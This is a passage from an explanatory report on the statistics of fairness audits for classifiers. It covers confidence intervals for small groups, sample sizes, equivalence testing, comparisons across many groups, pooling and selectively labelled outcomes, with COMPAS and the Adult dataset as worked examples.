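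*Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports the same differences between measures for classifiers that predict people's occupations. Gaps between men and women varied widely from one small sample to the next, and some gaps in true positive rates changed direction. The gap in flag rates was much steadier than the gap in predictive values, with a variance of about 0.01 compared with 0.2. The thesis recommends using flag rates when data are scarce, but they are a poor substitute for predictive values because they don't show whether the flags are right.

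### What chance produces when there is no true gap

In the example, the standard error of the PPV gap is

√(1.7² + 7.0²) = 7.2 points

In 95% of samples, the PPV gap produced by chance alone is therefore at most 14 points. Nearly half of audits would find a gap of at least 5 points, and about one in six would find at least 10, even though the classifier treats the groups identically.

The FOR has a much smaller standard error, about 1 point in the small group, so the auditor knows the NPV to within about 2 points. But the relative error in the small group's FOR is large, because the estimate depends on only about six missed cases. In 95% of samples, the number of missed cases falls between two and eleven, which puts the estimated FOR between 0.8% and 4.4%. An auditor could easily report that unflagged members of the small group are nearly twice as likely to have the outcome as unflagged members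 of the large group, or only a third as likely.

The PPV is noisy in absolute terms for two reasons. Few people receive a flag, and p(1 − p) is largest when p is near 50%, as it is here. The FOR has nearly five times as many people behind it, and its p(1 − p) is about a tenth as large. Relative error behaves differently. Dividing the standard error by p gives

relative standard error = √[ (1 − p) / (np) ]

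where np is the expected number of people with the outcome. When p is small, this is close to one divided by the square root of the number of cases. Six missed cases give a relative error of about 40%, however many unflagged people surround them. The PPV comes from 24 correct flags out of 51 and has a relative error of only 15%.

An auditor who used the *Aequitas* toolkit's band of 0.8 to 1.25 would fail this classifier about 15% of the time on the ratio of the groups' PPVs, and about 60% of the time on the ratio of their FORs. All of these failures would be due to sampling error, because the true ratios are exactly 1.

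Fixed thresholds for differences have the same weakness. Ferrara and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 random train-test splits of the COMPAS data and counted a gap in flag rates of more than 10 points as a violation. For one small group, defined by a combination of traits, roughly half the splits showed a violation. Using an interval that accounted for the group's size led to the same conclusion on every split.

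### Intervals for small counts

The Wald interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) is unreliable when a proportion is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the auditor finds two missed cases among the 249 unflagged people in the small group. The estimated FOR is 0.8%, and the interval runs from −0.3% to 1.9%. The lower end is impossible because a proportion can't be negative, and the interval excludes the true value of 2.4%.

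This happens because the standard error depends on the estimate. A sample with few missed cases gives an FOR that is too low and a standard error that is too small. In the example, the simple interval lies wholly below the true FOR in about 6% of samples and wholly above it in less than 1%, when each should happen 2.5% of the time. The errors therefore tend to make the classifier look safer than it is. If the auditor finds no missed cases, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. With 100 people in the group instead of 300, this would happen in about 13% of audits.

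Cutting off the impossible values in an interval hides how imprecise the estimate is. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023), which assessed a COVID-19 risk model, notes that one method's interval for Asian patients looked narrower than another's only because it stopped at zero.

Bowyer and colleagues tested confidence intervals on simulated data with known true proportions, spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 observations, simple 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer observations they contained it less often. The study was about language model benchmarks, but the result also applies to PPV because both a benchmark score and a PPV are proportions. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, had already warned that the simple interval's reliability is erratic and that textbook rules about when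 it is safe to use "cannot be trusted".

There are three common alternatives. The Wilson interval contains every value of p for which the estimate p̂ would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the estimate. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, 95% interval excludes a value of p only if, under that value, the probability of a count at or below the observed one, or of a count at or above it, is less than 2.5%. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

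The beta-binomial method is Bayesian and assumes that all values of p are equally likely before the data are seen. After k cases among n people, p follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution. Unlike a confidence interval, this interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given that assumption.

| Unflagged people | Missed cases | Simple | Wilson | Exact | Beta-binomial |
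|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 249 | 6 | 0.5% to 4.3% | 1.1% to 5.2% | 0.9% to 5.2% | 1.1% to 5.2% |
| 249 | 2 | −0.3% to 1.9% | 0.2% to 2.9% | 0.1% to 2.9% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| 83 | 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 4.4% | 0% to 4.3% | 0.03% to 4.3% |

The alternatives give similar intervals, and all of them contain the true 2.4% in every row. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or beta-binomial interval. For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, which is similar to the beta-binomial but adds one half to each count instead of one. The choice matters much less when the PPV is near 50%. For 24 correct flags out of 51, the simple interval is 33% to 61% and the Wilson interval is 34% to 60%.

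To get an interval for the gap between two groups, Bowyer and colleagues suggest drawing a random value from each group's beta distribution, subtracting one from the other, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Dividing the draws instead of subtracting them gives an interval for the ratio. Ferrara and colleagues use a similar simulation when any count behind the comparison is below 30, and the simple interval otherwise. An auditor who extended this rule to PPVs would use simulation in the example, because the small group has only 24 true positives and 27 false positives.

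Much audit software instead uses the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the audit sample, with replacement, and recalculates the gap for each one. The R package fairmetrics uses 2,500 resamples by default for the PPV difference and ratio, according to the documentation for its *eval_pos_pred_parity* function. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an audit of methods for correcting bias in an early warning system, used 5,000 for each of 216 intervals, including those for a group of only 42 people.

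Drawing more bootstrap resamples does not make up for a small sample. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals, like simple ones, contain the true value too rarely when samples are small. If an audit sample contains no missed cases, neither does any resample, and the bootstrap interval for the FOR is again a single point at zero. With the example classifier, a group of 42 people would have about seven flagged members, so the standard error of its PPV would be 19 points. The group would also have a more than 40% chance of containing no missed cases.

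### How large an audit sample has to be

An auditor who plans ahead can choose a sample large enough to detect a gap that matters. In a significance test, the auditor provisionally assumes that the true gap is zero, which is called the null hypothesis, and calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. This frequency is the p-value. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%, which is approximately the same as a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. The power of the test is the probability that a true gap of a given size will turn out significant. For 80% power, each group needs approximately

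n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people with the relevant prediction, where p₁ and p₂ are the true values in the two groups. Dividing by the share of the group that receives that prediction (17% for flags and 83% for the rest) gives the number of people to sample.

| True values in the two groups | People with that prediction, per group | People to sample, per group |
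|---|---|---|
| PPV of 47% and 52% | 1,570 flagged | 9,200 |
| PPV of 47% and 57% | 390 flagged | 2,300 |
| FOR of 2.4% and 3.6% | 3,160 unflagged | 3,800 |
| FOR of 2.4% and 4.8% | 940 unflagged | 1,100 |

Detecting a doubled false omission rate (FOR) takes far fewer people than detecting a 5-point PPV gap, even though the doubling is only 2.4 points. An auditor can therefore have enough data to detect a serious inequality among unflagged people but too little to say much about flagged ones.

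The size of the smaller group limits how precisely an auditor can estimate the PPV gap. With 300 people in one group and 5,000 in the other, the standard error of the gap is 7.2 points, and increasing the larger group to a million would reduce it only to 7.0. With the original group sizes, a true 5-point gap has only an 11% chance of reaching significance, and the gap would have to be about 20 points for 80% power. Doubling the small group's FOR would raise the expected number of missed cases from six to twelve. Since chance alone often gives as many as eleven, an auditor would detect the doubling only a little more than half the time.

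Low power also distorts the gaps that reach significance. With a standard error of 7.2 points, no estimated PPV gap smaller than 14 points can be significant. If the true gap is 5 points, every audit that finds a significant gap either overstates it by a factor of at least nearly three or gets its direction wrong. Readers who hear only about significant gaps in small groups will therefore think the gaps are larger than they are.

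Some groups are too small to show a statistically significant gap. Ferrara and colleagues calculate the minimum group size for differences in flag rates. If 90% of the population receives the negative prediction, a group in which everyone receives it needs at least 35 members before the difference is significant. The false omission rate (FOR) has a similar limit. If the FOR elsewhere is 2.4%, a group needs at least 152 unflagged people before finding no missed cases among them is evidence that its own FOR is lower.

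### Are the COMPAS gaps due to chance?

The COMPAS groups were much larger. With 2,174 flagged Black defendants and 854 flagged white defendants, the standard errors of the two PPVs are 1.0 and 1.7 points, so the gap of 3.8 points has a standard error of 2.0. The NPVs, calculated from 1,522 unflagged Black defendants and 1,600 unflagged white defendants, differ by 6.1 points, with a standard error of 1.7. The last two rows show the same calculation for the violent-crime score.

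| | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV, any new arrest | 3.8 points | 2.0 | −0.03 to 7.7 | 0.6 to 7.1 |
| NPV, any new arrest | 6.1 points | 1.7 | 2.9 to 9.4 | 3.4 to 8.9 |
| PPV, violent crime | 3.9 points | 2.1 | −0.2 to 8.0 | 0.5 to 7.3 |
| NPV, violent crime | 2.0 points | 0.9 | 0.2 to 3.8 | 0.5 to 3.5 |

The NPV gap for any new arrest is too large to be explained by chance. If the true NPVs were equal, a gap this large would occur in about one sample in 4,000. The PPV gap for the same outcome is borderline, with a p-value of about 0.05. So Northpointe's claim of equal accuracy is false for people rated low risk and uncertain for people rated higher risk.

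ProPublica used every pretrial defendant for whom it had a score and two years of records, rather than a random sample, so the gaps among those defendants have no sampling error. The standard errors matter for judging whether the gaps would recur among similar defendants, which a county needs to know when deciding whether to keep the tool.

Chouldechova concluded that COMPAS satisfies PPV parity from a graph of the two groups' PPVs with 95% error bars. At ProPublica's cut-off, the bars overlap, running from 61% to 65% for Black defendants and from 56% to 62% for white defendants. But overlap is a poor test of whether two values differ. Here the bars would stop overlapping only if the gap between the PPVs exceeded 5.3 points, the sum of the bars' half-widths, whereas a gap of 3.9 points would be significant. More importantly, even a gap that is not significant may be real.

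### Testing for parity instead of for a gap

A gap that is not statistically significant is compatible with parity, but usually also with a substantial inequality. The interval for the COMPAS PPV gap includes both zero and 7 points. For this reason, Huang and Hooker (2026) argue in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that significance tests can never provide positive evidence of fairness. A company that passes whenever its audit finds no significant gap also has an incentive to collect little data, since that is the easiest way to pass.

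Large samples cause the opposite problem, because tests then detect gaps too small to act on. With a million people in each group and the example classifier, a PPV gap of about a third of a point would be significant. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) reports a PPV gap of 1.2 points in one model as about 14 standard errors from zero. The 14 must be too high, because it implies a standard error of 0.08 points. Even if all 250,000 records had received the same prediction, with the groups equal in size and both PPVs at 90%, the standard error would be 0.12 points. A correct test on this much data would still detect gaps too small to act on.

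Huang and Hooker recommend equivalence testing, which drug regulators have long used to check that two drugs have nearly the same effect. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable gap. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least as large as the margin, and the classifier passes only if the data provide strong evidence against this. To test it, the auditor calculates a 90% interval for the gap and checks whether all of it lies within the margin. The level is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, one for each direction, each with a 5% error rate.

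With a margin of 5 points, neither COMPAS gap for new arrests passes, because the 90% intervals extend to 7.1 points for the PPV and 8.9 for the NPV. Neither gap fails, because under Huang and Hooker's protocol a gap fails only if its entire interval lies outside the margin, and both intervals begin inside it. Both gaps therefore receive the protocol's third verdict, "insufficient information". For the NPV, the auditor can be confident that a gap exists but not that it exceeds 5 points.

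The gap in violent-crime NPV is significant but still passes because its whole interval lies below 5 points. This shows a weakness of margins measured in points. Among defendants whom COMPAS did not flag for violence, 9.1% of Black defendants and 7.1% of white defendants had the outcome, a ratio of 1.28. The 90% interval for that ratio is 1.06 to 1.54, so the tool would fail if the largest acceptable ratio were 1.25. Huang and Hooker require companies to pass on both differences and ratios.

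A classifier whose true gap is acceptable still needs a large sample to pass reliably. In the example, where there is no true gap, it takes about 10,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing on PPV with a 5-point margin. The sample-size formula in Huang and Hooker's paper gives only about 7,200 because it accounts for error in only one direction. With 7,200 people per group, the chance of passing is about 60%. If the true gap is 2 points, which is still acceptable, an 80% chance takes about 20,000 people per group. For the FOR, with no true gap and a largest acceptable ratio of 1.25, it takes about 17,000 per group, which would include about 340 missed cases in each.

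*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also uses a tolerance, but its null hypothesis is that the gap lies within it, so the burden of proof falls on whoever alleges a violation. Under that rule, COMPAS would not be found in violation on either predictive value for new arrests, because an NPV gap of 6.1 points is less than one standard error above the tolerance of 5. Under the opposite null hypothesis, the same counts would not be enough to approve the tool. Most existing tests use neither version and usually take a fixed dataset and a null hypothesis of exactly zero gap, according to *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026).

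*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) calls the two starting points the optimist's and pessimist's models. Until the data show otherwise, an optimist presumes that the classifier is fair to a group, and a pessimist presumes that it is unfair. Suppose that a regulator requires a PPV of at least 40%, and the audit finds 47% for the example's small group, based on 51 flagged people. A pessimist subtracts 1.64 standard errors, gets 36%, and refuses to certify the classifier. An optimist adds 1.64 standard errors, gets 59%, and does not object, since the result is not below 40%.

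The pessimist's rule gives the better incentive to a company that controls how much data it collects, because a larger sample makes a fair classifier more likely to pass. But when a group is small, the rule can be impossible to satisfy. With 300 people in the small group, the 90% interval for the PPV gap extends almost 12 points on either side of the estimate, so no classifier with this flag rate and PPV could pass a 5-point test, even if the audit found a gap of zero. A regulator who treated that result as a failure would be penalising the company for the size of the group, but treating it as a pass would leave the group unprotected.

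## Comparing many groups with few labels

Most audits compare more than two groups. Discrimination law protects several traits, and a classifier can also work badly for an intersectional group, meaning people who share a combination of those traits, such as Black women under 25. Six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes produce 36 intersectional groups, many of them tiny. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, give the example of Adult, a standard dataset in fairness research that holds census records for 48,842 people. Some of its groups by race and sex have fewer than 50 members, and many of its groups by race and ten-year age band have only one. An auditor also needs a label (a recorded outcome) for each person, and often only some people have one.

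### Why the largest gap grows with the number of groups

Suppose an auditor tests the example classifier, whose true PPV is 47%, on ten groups of 300 people with the same base rate. Each group has about 51 flagged members, so each estimated PPV has a standard error of 7 points. On average, the highest of ten such estimates lies 1.54 standard errors above the true value and the lowest lies 1.54 below it:

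expected range = 2 × 1.54 × 7 = 21.5 points

In a typical audit, the estimated PPVs would range from about 36% to 58%, even though the classifier's true PPV is the same for every group. The range grows with the number of groups, because each additional group is another chance to get an extreme estimate.

| Groups | Pairs of groups | Expected range | Chance that at least one pair differs significantly |
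|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7.9 points | 5% |
| 5 | 10 | 16.3 points | 29% |
| 10 | 45 | 21.5 points | 63% |
| 20 | 190 | 26.1 points | 92% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 31.5 points | over 99% |

A gap of 19.4 points between two groups is significant at the 5% level only if the auditor chose that pair before looking at the data. An auditor who tests the highest group against the lowest has chosen the pair because its gap is large. With ten groups, that gap would have to exceed 31 points to be significant at the 5% level.

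The FOR has the same problem. Each of the ten groups is expected to have six missed cases among its 249 unflagged members. By chance, the group with the most will typically have about ten, and the group with the fewest two or three. An auditor who divides the highest FOR by the lowest will get a ratio of around four when the true ratio is 1.

### Summary measures that overstate inequality

With dozens of groups, auditors often reduce the results to one number, such as the range or the average distance from the mean. Lum and colleagues examined six such measures and found that all of them overstate the true differences on average. When they simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups, the overstatement grew with the number of groups. A classifier that is equally uneven across 15 age groups and 40 languages will therefore look more uneven across languages.

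For one of the six, the variance between groups, they derive the exact size of the error:

expected variance of the estimates = true variance + average squared standard error

The correction subtracts the last term and sets any negative result to zero. For example, if the ten estimated PPVs have a standard deviation of 9 points, their variance is 81. Subtracting 7² = 49 leaves 32, so the true PPVs have an estimated standard deviation of 5.7 points. Statisticians have used this correction since the 1950s, and it is common in meta-analysis, where the groups are separate studies of the same effect.

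Bootstrap intervals for the variance across groups need a second correction. The audit sample already contains sampling error, and resampling from it adds nearly the same amount again, so Lum and colleagues subtract almost twice the first correction from each resample's variance. They tested this "double-corrected" estimator on 100 simulated groups. When all groups had the same true performance, 95% bootstrap intervals without the second correction never contained the true variance of zero in 1,000 runs, while the double-corrected intervals contained it more than 99% of the time. When true performance differed across groups, the intervals contained the true variance 10–15% of the time with no correction, 60–68% with one and 93–95% with both.

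They trained a classifier on the Adult data to predict who earns more than $50,000 and compared its true positive rates by race and by age. The uncorrected intervals for the differences indicated clear gaps, but the double-corrected ones included zero. The rates may still differ, but a developer who retrained the model to remove the apparent gaps might have made it worse for everyone for no benefit.

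A variance also doesn't show which groups differ. An auditor who wants to know whether flags on older women are reliable needs a conclusion about that group that accounts for all the other groups in the audit.

### Certifying a group and flagging a group

Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, provide such conclusions with a bootstrap that handles all the groups at once. For a PPV audit, the sample is everyone the classifier flagged. The procedure for a lower bound on each group's gap is:

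1. Estimate how far each group's PPV is from a target, such as the PPV of all flagged people.
2. Draw a bootstrap resample and recalculate every gap.
3. For each group, subtract the original gap from the new one and multiply the result by roughly √p / s. Here p is the group's share of the sample, and s is the standard deviation of the outcome in the whole sample. Record only the largest result across all groups.
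4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times, and find the value t that 95% of the recorded maximums do not exceed.
5. Set each group's lower bound at its estimated gap minus t × s / √p.

Because t comes from the most extreme group in each resample, all the bounds hold at once in about 95% of large samples. Upper bounds work the same way. Estimates for small groups vary widely, so without the scaling in step 3, those groups would determine t and large groups would get needlessly loose bounds. The scaling has a floor on group size, set at 1% of the sample in the experiments. Below that floor the bounds widen quickly, and a group half that size gets a margin four times as wide as a group at the floor.

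Covering many groups makes every bound looser. For ten separate groups with standard errors of 7 points and a known target, the margin is about 18 points, compared with 11.5 for a single group chosen in advance. The margin widens less when groups overlap, as women and women under 25 do, because the errors in their estimates are correlated, and the bootstrap reproduces this correlation. The simplest alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of groups and ignores any overlap.

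An auditor can use the method to certify groups or to flag them. Certifying a group means concluding that its gap is acceptably small. Flagging a group means concluding that its gap is larger than some tolerance, and it has nothing to do with the classifier's flags on people. Cherian and Candès attach a different guarantee to each:

- **Certifying.** The probability that even one certificate is false, anywhere in the audit, is at most a chosen level such as 10%.
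- **Flagging.** On average, at most a chosen share of the flagged groups, such as 10%, are flagged falsely. Statisticians call this share the false discovery rate.

They set the stricter standard for certificates because a false certificate does more damage than a false flag. That is reasonable if a flag leads only to a closer look, but less so if it leads straight to retraining. A group can also receive neither verdict, as small groups usually do.

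To flag groups, the auditor calculates a p-value for each group against the hypothesis that its gap is within the tolerance, then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the p-values of all m groups from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 10% / m, and flags the first k groups. With 48 groups, a single flagged group must have a p-value below about 0.2%, but if five groups are flagged, the fifth p-value can be as high as about 1%.

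Both guarantees are for large samples. In one simulation with a 10% limit on false certificates, at least one false certificate occurred in 14.5% of runs with 100 people, 17% with 400 and 9.5% with 1,600. The auditor must also choose the groups without using the data on which they will be tested. Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the sample, searching one part for suspicious groups and testing them on the other.

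### What the method finds in the COMPAS data

Cherian and Candès applied both procedures to COMPAS, counting scores of 5 or more as flags. They first compared the PPVs of Black and white defendants, using 2,525 flagged people, and certified with 90% confidence that the PPV was at least 1.87 points higher for Black defendants. This supports Northpointe's claim that a flag was no less reliable for Black defendants, but it also means COMPAS lacked exact PPV parity. The one-sided 90% bound is a weaker test than the 95% interval calculated earlier from ProPublica's counts, which just included zero. The same kind of bound, calculated from those counts, is 1.3 points.

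They then calculated simultaneous intervals for the difference in PPV between each of 58 groups, defined by race, sex and age, and white defendants. They read the results as validating PPV parity for several groups of Black defendants but not all. Young men appeared to have higher PPVs. Simultaneous intervals are wide for small groups, so an interval that includes zero is weak evidence of parity.

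The method flagged only three groups whose PPV was at least 5 points below average: women, women under 25, and white women under 25. Each group contains the next, so this may be one finding rather than three. It fits ProPublica's figures, in which high-risk women reoffended far less often than high-risk men. When the method searched for false positive rates at least 5 points above average, it flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Comparing only Black and white defendants would have missed the lower PPV among women, and checking only PPVs would have missed the high false positive rates among young defendants.

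### Borrowing strength from other groups

Simultaneous intervals describe the noise in small groups but do not reduce it. Partial pooling reduces it, by moving each group's estimate towards the average of all groups. The smaller the group, the further its estimate moves:

pooled estimate = w × group's own estimate + (1 − w) × overall average, where w = n / (n + λ)

Here n is the number of people used to compute the group's estimate, and λ sets the strength of the pooling. *MESD* (2026) uses this formula to reduce noise in a measure of how stable a model's explanations are across intersectional groups. The formula works equally well for a PPV, with n as the number of flagged people.

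The natural choice of λ depends on how much the groups' true PPVs differ. If their standard deviation is τ, then λ = PPV × (1 − PPV) / τ², where PPV is the average. With an average PPV of 47% and a τ of 5 points, λ is about 100. A group with 51 flagged members then has a weight of 0.34, and a group with 850 has a weight of 0.89. If the small group's own PPV is 30%, its pooled estimate is 41%. Over many small groups like this, the typical error falls from 7 points to about 4.

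That improvement is an average, and pooling makes the estimate worse for a group that really is different, because the auditor has assumed that the group resembles the others, which is what the audit was supposed to check. Suppose the classifier works much worse for one small group, with a true PPV of 27%. Its pooled estimate will average 40%, so a true gap of 20 points shrinks to less than 7. The typical error for this group is about 13 points, nearly twice what it would be without pooling.

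The choice of τ can make this worse. Auditors usually estimate τ from the groups themselves, for instance with the corrected variance that Lum and colleagues recommend. If most groups are alike, the estimate of τ may be close to zero, and then every group gets nearly the same pooled PPV regardless of its own data. Publishing the unpooled estimates and their intervals next to the pooled ones would at least let readers see how far pooling moved each group's estimate.

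### Using cases without recorded outcomes

Many organisations have a score for everyone but outcomes for only a few. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, use the unlabelled cases as well to reduce the noise in estimated gaps between groups. In their simulation, one group makes up 20% of the data, both groups have a base rate of 20%, and the true positive rates are 95% and 90%. An auditor using only labelled cases needs at least 96,000 of them for a 95% chance that the estimated gap in true positive rates falls between 4 and 6 points. A PPV gap can require more. With the example classifier's flag rate of 17% and PPVs near 50%, estimating the gap to within 1 point would take about 350,000 labelled cases.

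Their method replaces missing outcomes with probabilities. For each group, it uses the labelled cases to fit a calibration curve, which converts a score s into the probability of the outcome:

f(s) = 1 / (1 + exp[ −c − a log s + b log(1 − s) ])

The curve leaves the score unchanged when a = b = 1 and c = 0. Other values correct scores that are too high, too low or too extreme. The method then applies the group's curve to the group's unlabelled members and combines the resulting probabilities with the recorded outcomes. To estimate a group's PPV this way, an auditor would average over its flagged members, counting 1 or 0 for those with a known outcome and f(s) for the rest.

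Ji and colleagues tested the method by hiding most of the labels in datasets where every outcome was known. The table gives the average error, in points, for a small neural network that predicts rearrest from ProPublica's data. The beta-binomial estimates use only labelled cases.

| Gap estimated | Labelled cases | Raw frequencies | Beta-binomial | With unlabelled cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by race | 10 | 31.5 | 21.0 | 4.2 |
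| Accuracy, by race | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| True positive rate, by sex | 200 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 1.9 |

The gains are largest when labels are scarce. But if the true calibration curve has a shape that the formula can't reproduce, the estimate stays wrong however many unlabelled cases there are, and the intervals can be too narrow. On the Adult data, the 95% intervals for the accuracy gap by race contained the true value 99.9% of the time with 10 labels, but 92.3% of the time with 100.

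When predictive values are compared, unlabelled cases show precisely whether flagged people in the two groups have different scores, but outcomes are needed to tell whether the same score means different things in each group. Ji and colleagues partially pool the values of a, b and c across groups, so most of the information about the curve for a small group with few labels comes from other groups. They found that this pooling prevents occasional very large errors. It also makes the method likely to miss cases where scores overstate risk in only one small group.

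### Tests that adapt to group size

The size-adaptive test that Ferrara and colleagues published in 2025 compares each group with everyone outside it, without pooling the groups or using unlabelled cases. It switches from the simple interval to a Bayesian simulation when any count is below 30, and reports a violation if the 95% interval excludes zero.

One group in the Adult data shows why the switch is necessary. It consisted of two girls under 18, and the classifier gave neither a positive prediction. The simple interval for the gap between their rate of positive predictions and everyone else's ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for a sample of two. The bootstrap gave the same interval. The Bayesian interval ran from −19 to +49 points, correctly reflecting that the data provide almost no information about the group.

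The cut-off of 30 is a rule of thumb, but the results don't depend much on it. Across all groups and 20 random splits of the Adult data, the test found 1,159 violations when the cut-off was 1, 1,118 when it was 5, and about 1,097 for any value from 20 to 1,000. The switch deals only with small counts, so an auditor who runs the test on 58 groups at the 5% level should still expect about three false alarms if no group differs, and needs a correction such as Benjamini–Hochberg.

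Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, uses the term "resolution limit" for the smallest gap that an audit can detect in a group of a given size. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds a new measure from the size-adaptive intervals. A group's "significant excess" is the distance from zero to the nearer end of its interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. If a group's gap is 20 points and the interval runs from 6 to 34, the excess is 6 points. Averaging the excess over all groups gives a single score for the classifier.

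The score filters out most random gaps, but it also understates real gaps in small groups. With the example classifier, a measured PPV gap of 20 points gives an excess of about 6 if the smaller group has 51 flagged members, and about 15 if both groups have 850. Ranking groups by excess would therefore put the small group lower, even though its measured gap is the same.

The paper also applies this idea to training. Ordinary methods penalise a model for every gap in the training data, including gaps that are only noise. The new method, SAFER, mostly penalises gaps supported by enough statistical evidence. On a German credit dataset with 500 training records and 32 groups, almost no gap met that standard, and SAFER kept the model's log loss (a penalty for inaccurate probabilities) at about 0.53, the level without any fairness penalty. Without the evidence requirement, a strong penalty raised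 the loss to 0.69, which is what a model would get by giving everyone a 50% chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges that a real gap in a small group may never meet the standard, in which case SAFER does little to correct it.

### Which methods cover predictive values

Most of this work concerns flag rates and error rates. Only one of the methods has been tried on predictive values.

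| Source | Group measures tested | Use for predictive values |
|---|---|---|
| Lum and colleagues | Flag rates, true and false positive rates | They name PPV as a suitable measure but do not test it |
| Cherian and Candès | False positive rates, PPV and others | Tested on PPV; the same formula covers NPV |
| Ji and colleagues | Accuracy, true and false positive rates | Possible, since the method estimates the missing outcomes |
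| Ferrara and colleagues | Flag rates, true positive rates | Their general theorem applies, but they do not test it |
| *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* | Flag rates, true positive rates | The definition of significant excess applies, but the paper does not test it |

NPVs need particular care when the outcome is rare, because a small group may have no missed cases in the audit sample. The guarantee that Cherian and Candès give for flagging groups fails for such a group, since it assumes that the outcome varies within every group. Their bounds for certifying groups avoid this failure under their recommended setting, which uses the variation in the whole sample instead of each group's own. To flag groups by FOR, an auditor would do better to take the p-values for small groups from a method designed for small counts, such as the exact or beta-binomial one.

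## Outcomes that are missing, mislabelled or unevenly sampled

Standard errors and confidence intervals measure only sampling error. They assume that the audit sample is a random draw from the people the classifier sorts, and that every recorded outcome and group is correct. If one of these assumptions fails, the estimate is systematically too high or too low, and a larger sample makes it more precise without correcting the bias. In *De-Biasing the Bias*, Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) simulated an audit of false negative rates in which the auditor had to guess people's group. As the sample grew from 1,000 people to 10,000, the sampling error shrank but the systematic error did not.

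### Outcomes seen only for some people

A lender finds out whether approved applicants repay, but never whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A fraud team investigates the claims that a classifier flags and pays the rest without investigating them. The 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem* gave this problem its name, but medicine has an older name for it, verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), estimates of a test's accuracy can be biased when doctors confirm the diagnosis only in patients they select for a definitive test.

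How the flag is used determines which predictive value can't be measured. The fraud team can measure its PPV but not its NPV, and the same is true of the lender if repayment counts as the positive outcome. A court that detains everyone a tool flags can measure the NPV but not the PPV, because it never sees what the flagged people would have done if released. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, note that ProPublica's COMPAS data leave out defendants who remained in jail. The PPVs of 63% and 59% therefore describe only the flagged defendants whom the court released.

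When outcomes are missing, an auditor can always calculate the lowest and highest values that the PPV or FOR could take. Suppose a court releases 70 of 100 flagged defendants and 42 of them are arrested again. If none of the 30 detained defendants would have been arrested again, the PPV is 42%, and if all of them would have been, it is 72%. The width of this range equals the share of outcomes that are missing, so a larger sample with the same share missing does not narrow it. For the fraud team, which checks no unflagged claims, the FOR could be anything from 0% to 100%.

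Checking a random sample of unflagged cases is the most reliable remedy. With a true FOR of 2.4%, 200 checks find about five missed cases on average, and usually between one and nine. If the auditor finds exactly five, the 95% Wilson interval for the FOR runs from 1.1% to 5.7%. A sample of this size can rule out a serious failure in one group, but it is too small to compare two groups. Detecting that one group's FOR is twice another's takes about 940 checks in each group.

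No analysis of the flagged cases can replace these checks. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves this for systems that select a pool of candidates from a larger collection. Labels on the selected items give no information about how many relevant items the system left out. Even an auditor who uses earlier results to choose each item must label nearly as many excluded items as the paper's audit designs require.

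The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses random checks to assess its *Universal Credit Advances Model*, which flags possible fraud in requests for advance payments of a welfare benefit. The department compares staff decisions on flagged requests with those on a stratified random sample, and reports that the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. If the sample represents all requests, this figure is the PPV divided by the base rate. Multiplying it by the flag rate gives the share of fraud that the model catches, so a model that flagged 10% of requests would catch 30% of the fraud. The PPV and FOR can't be calculated from the ratio alone, but they can be calculated from the counts behind it. The outcome is a staff member's decision, so the comparison depends on staff judging flagged and unflagged requests by the same standard.

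Random checks are harder in lending, where the lender would have to approve people it expects to default. An auditor can instead fill in the missing outcomes with a model. The model learns how often approved applicants with given features repay, and the auditor applies it to the rejected ones. Coston and colleagues state two assumptions behind this method:

- **Selection on observables.** Approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded features would repay equally often. This fails if loan officers also rely on something the data leave out, such as an interview.
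- **Positivity.** Every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. This fails if the classifier alone decides, because nobody below the cut-off ever gets a loan.

Coston and colleagues tested the method on 7,414 personal loan applications to an Australian bank, which funded 44.9% of them. They simulated funding decisions and defaults for all applicants, so they knew the outcomes a real auditor would miss. Evaluating the models only on funded applicants understated the gap in average predicted risk between disadvantaged and other regions among all applicants. Models that filled in the missing outcomes mostly did better, but the simulated defaults depended only on recorded features, so selection on observables held by design.

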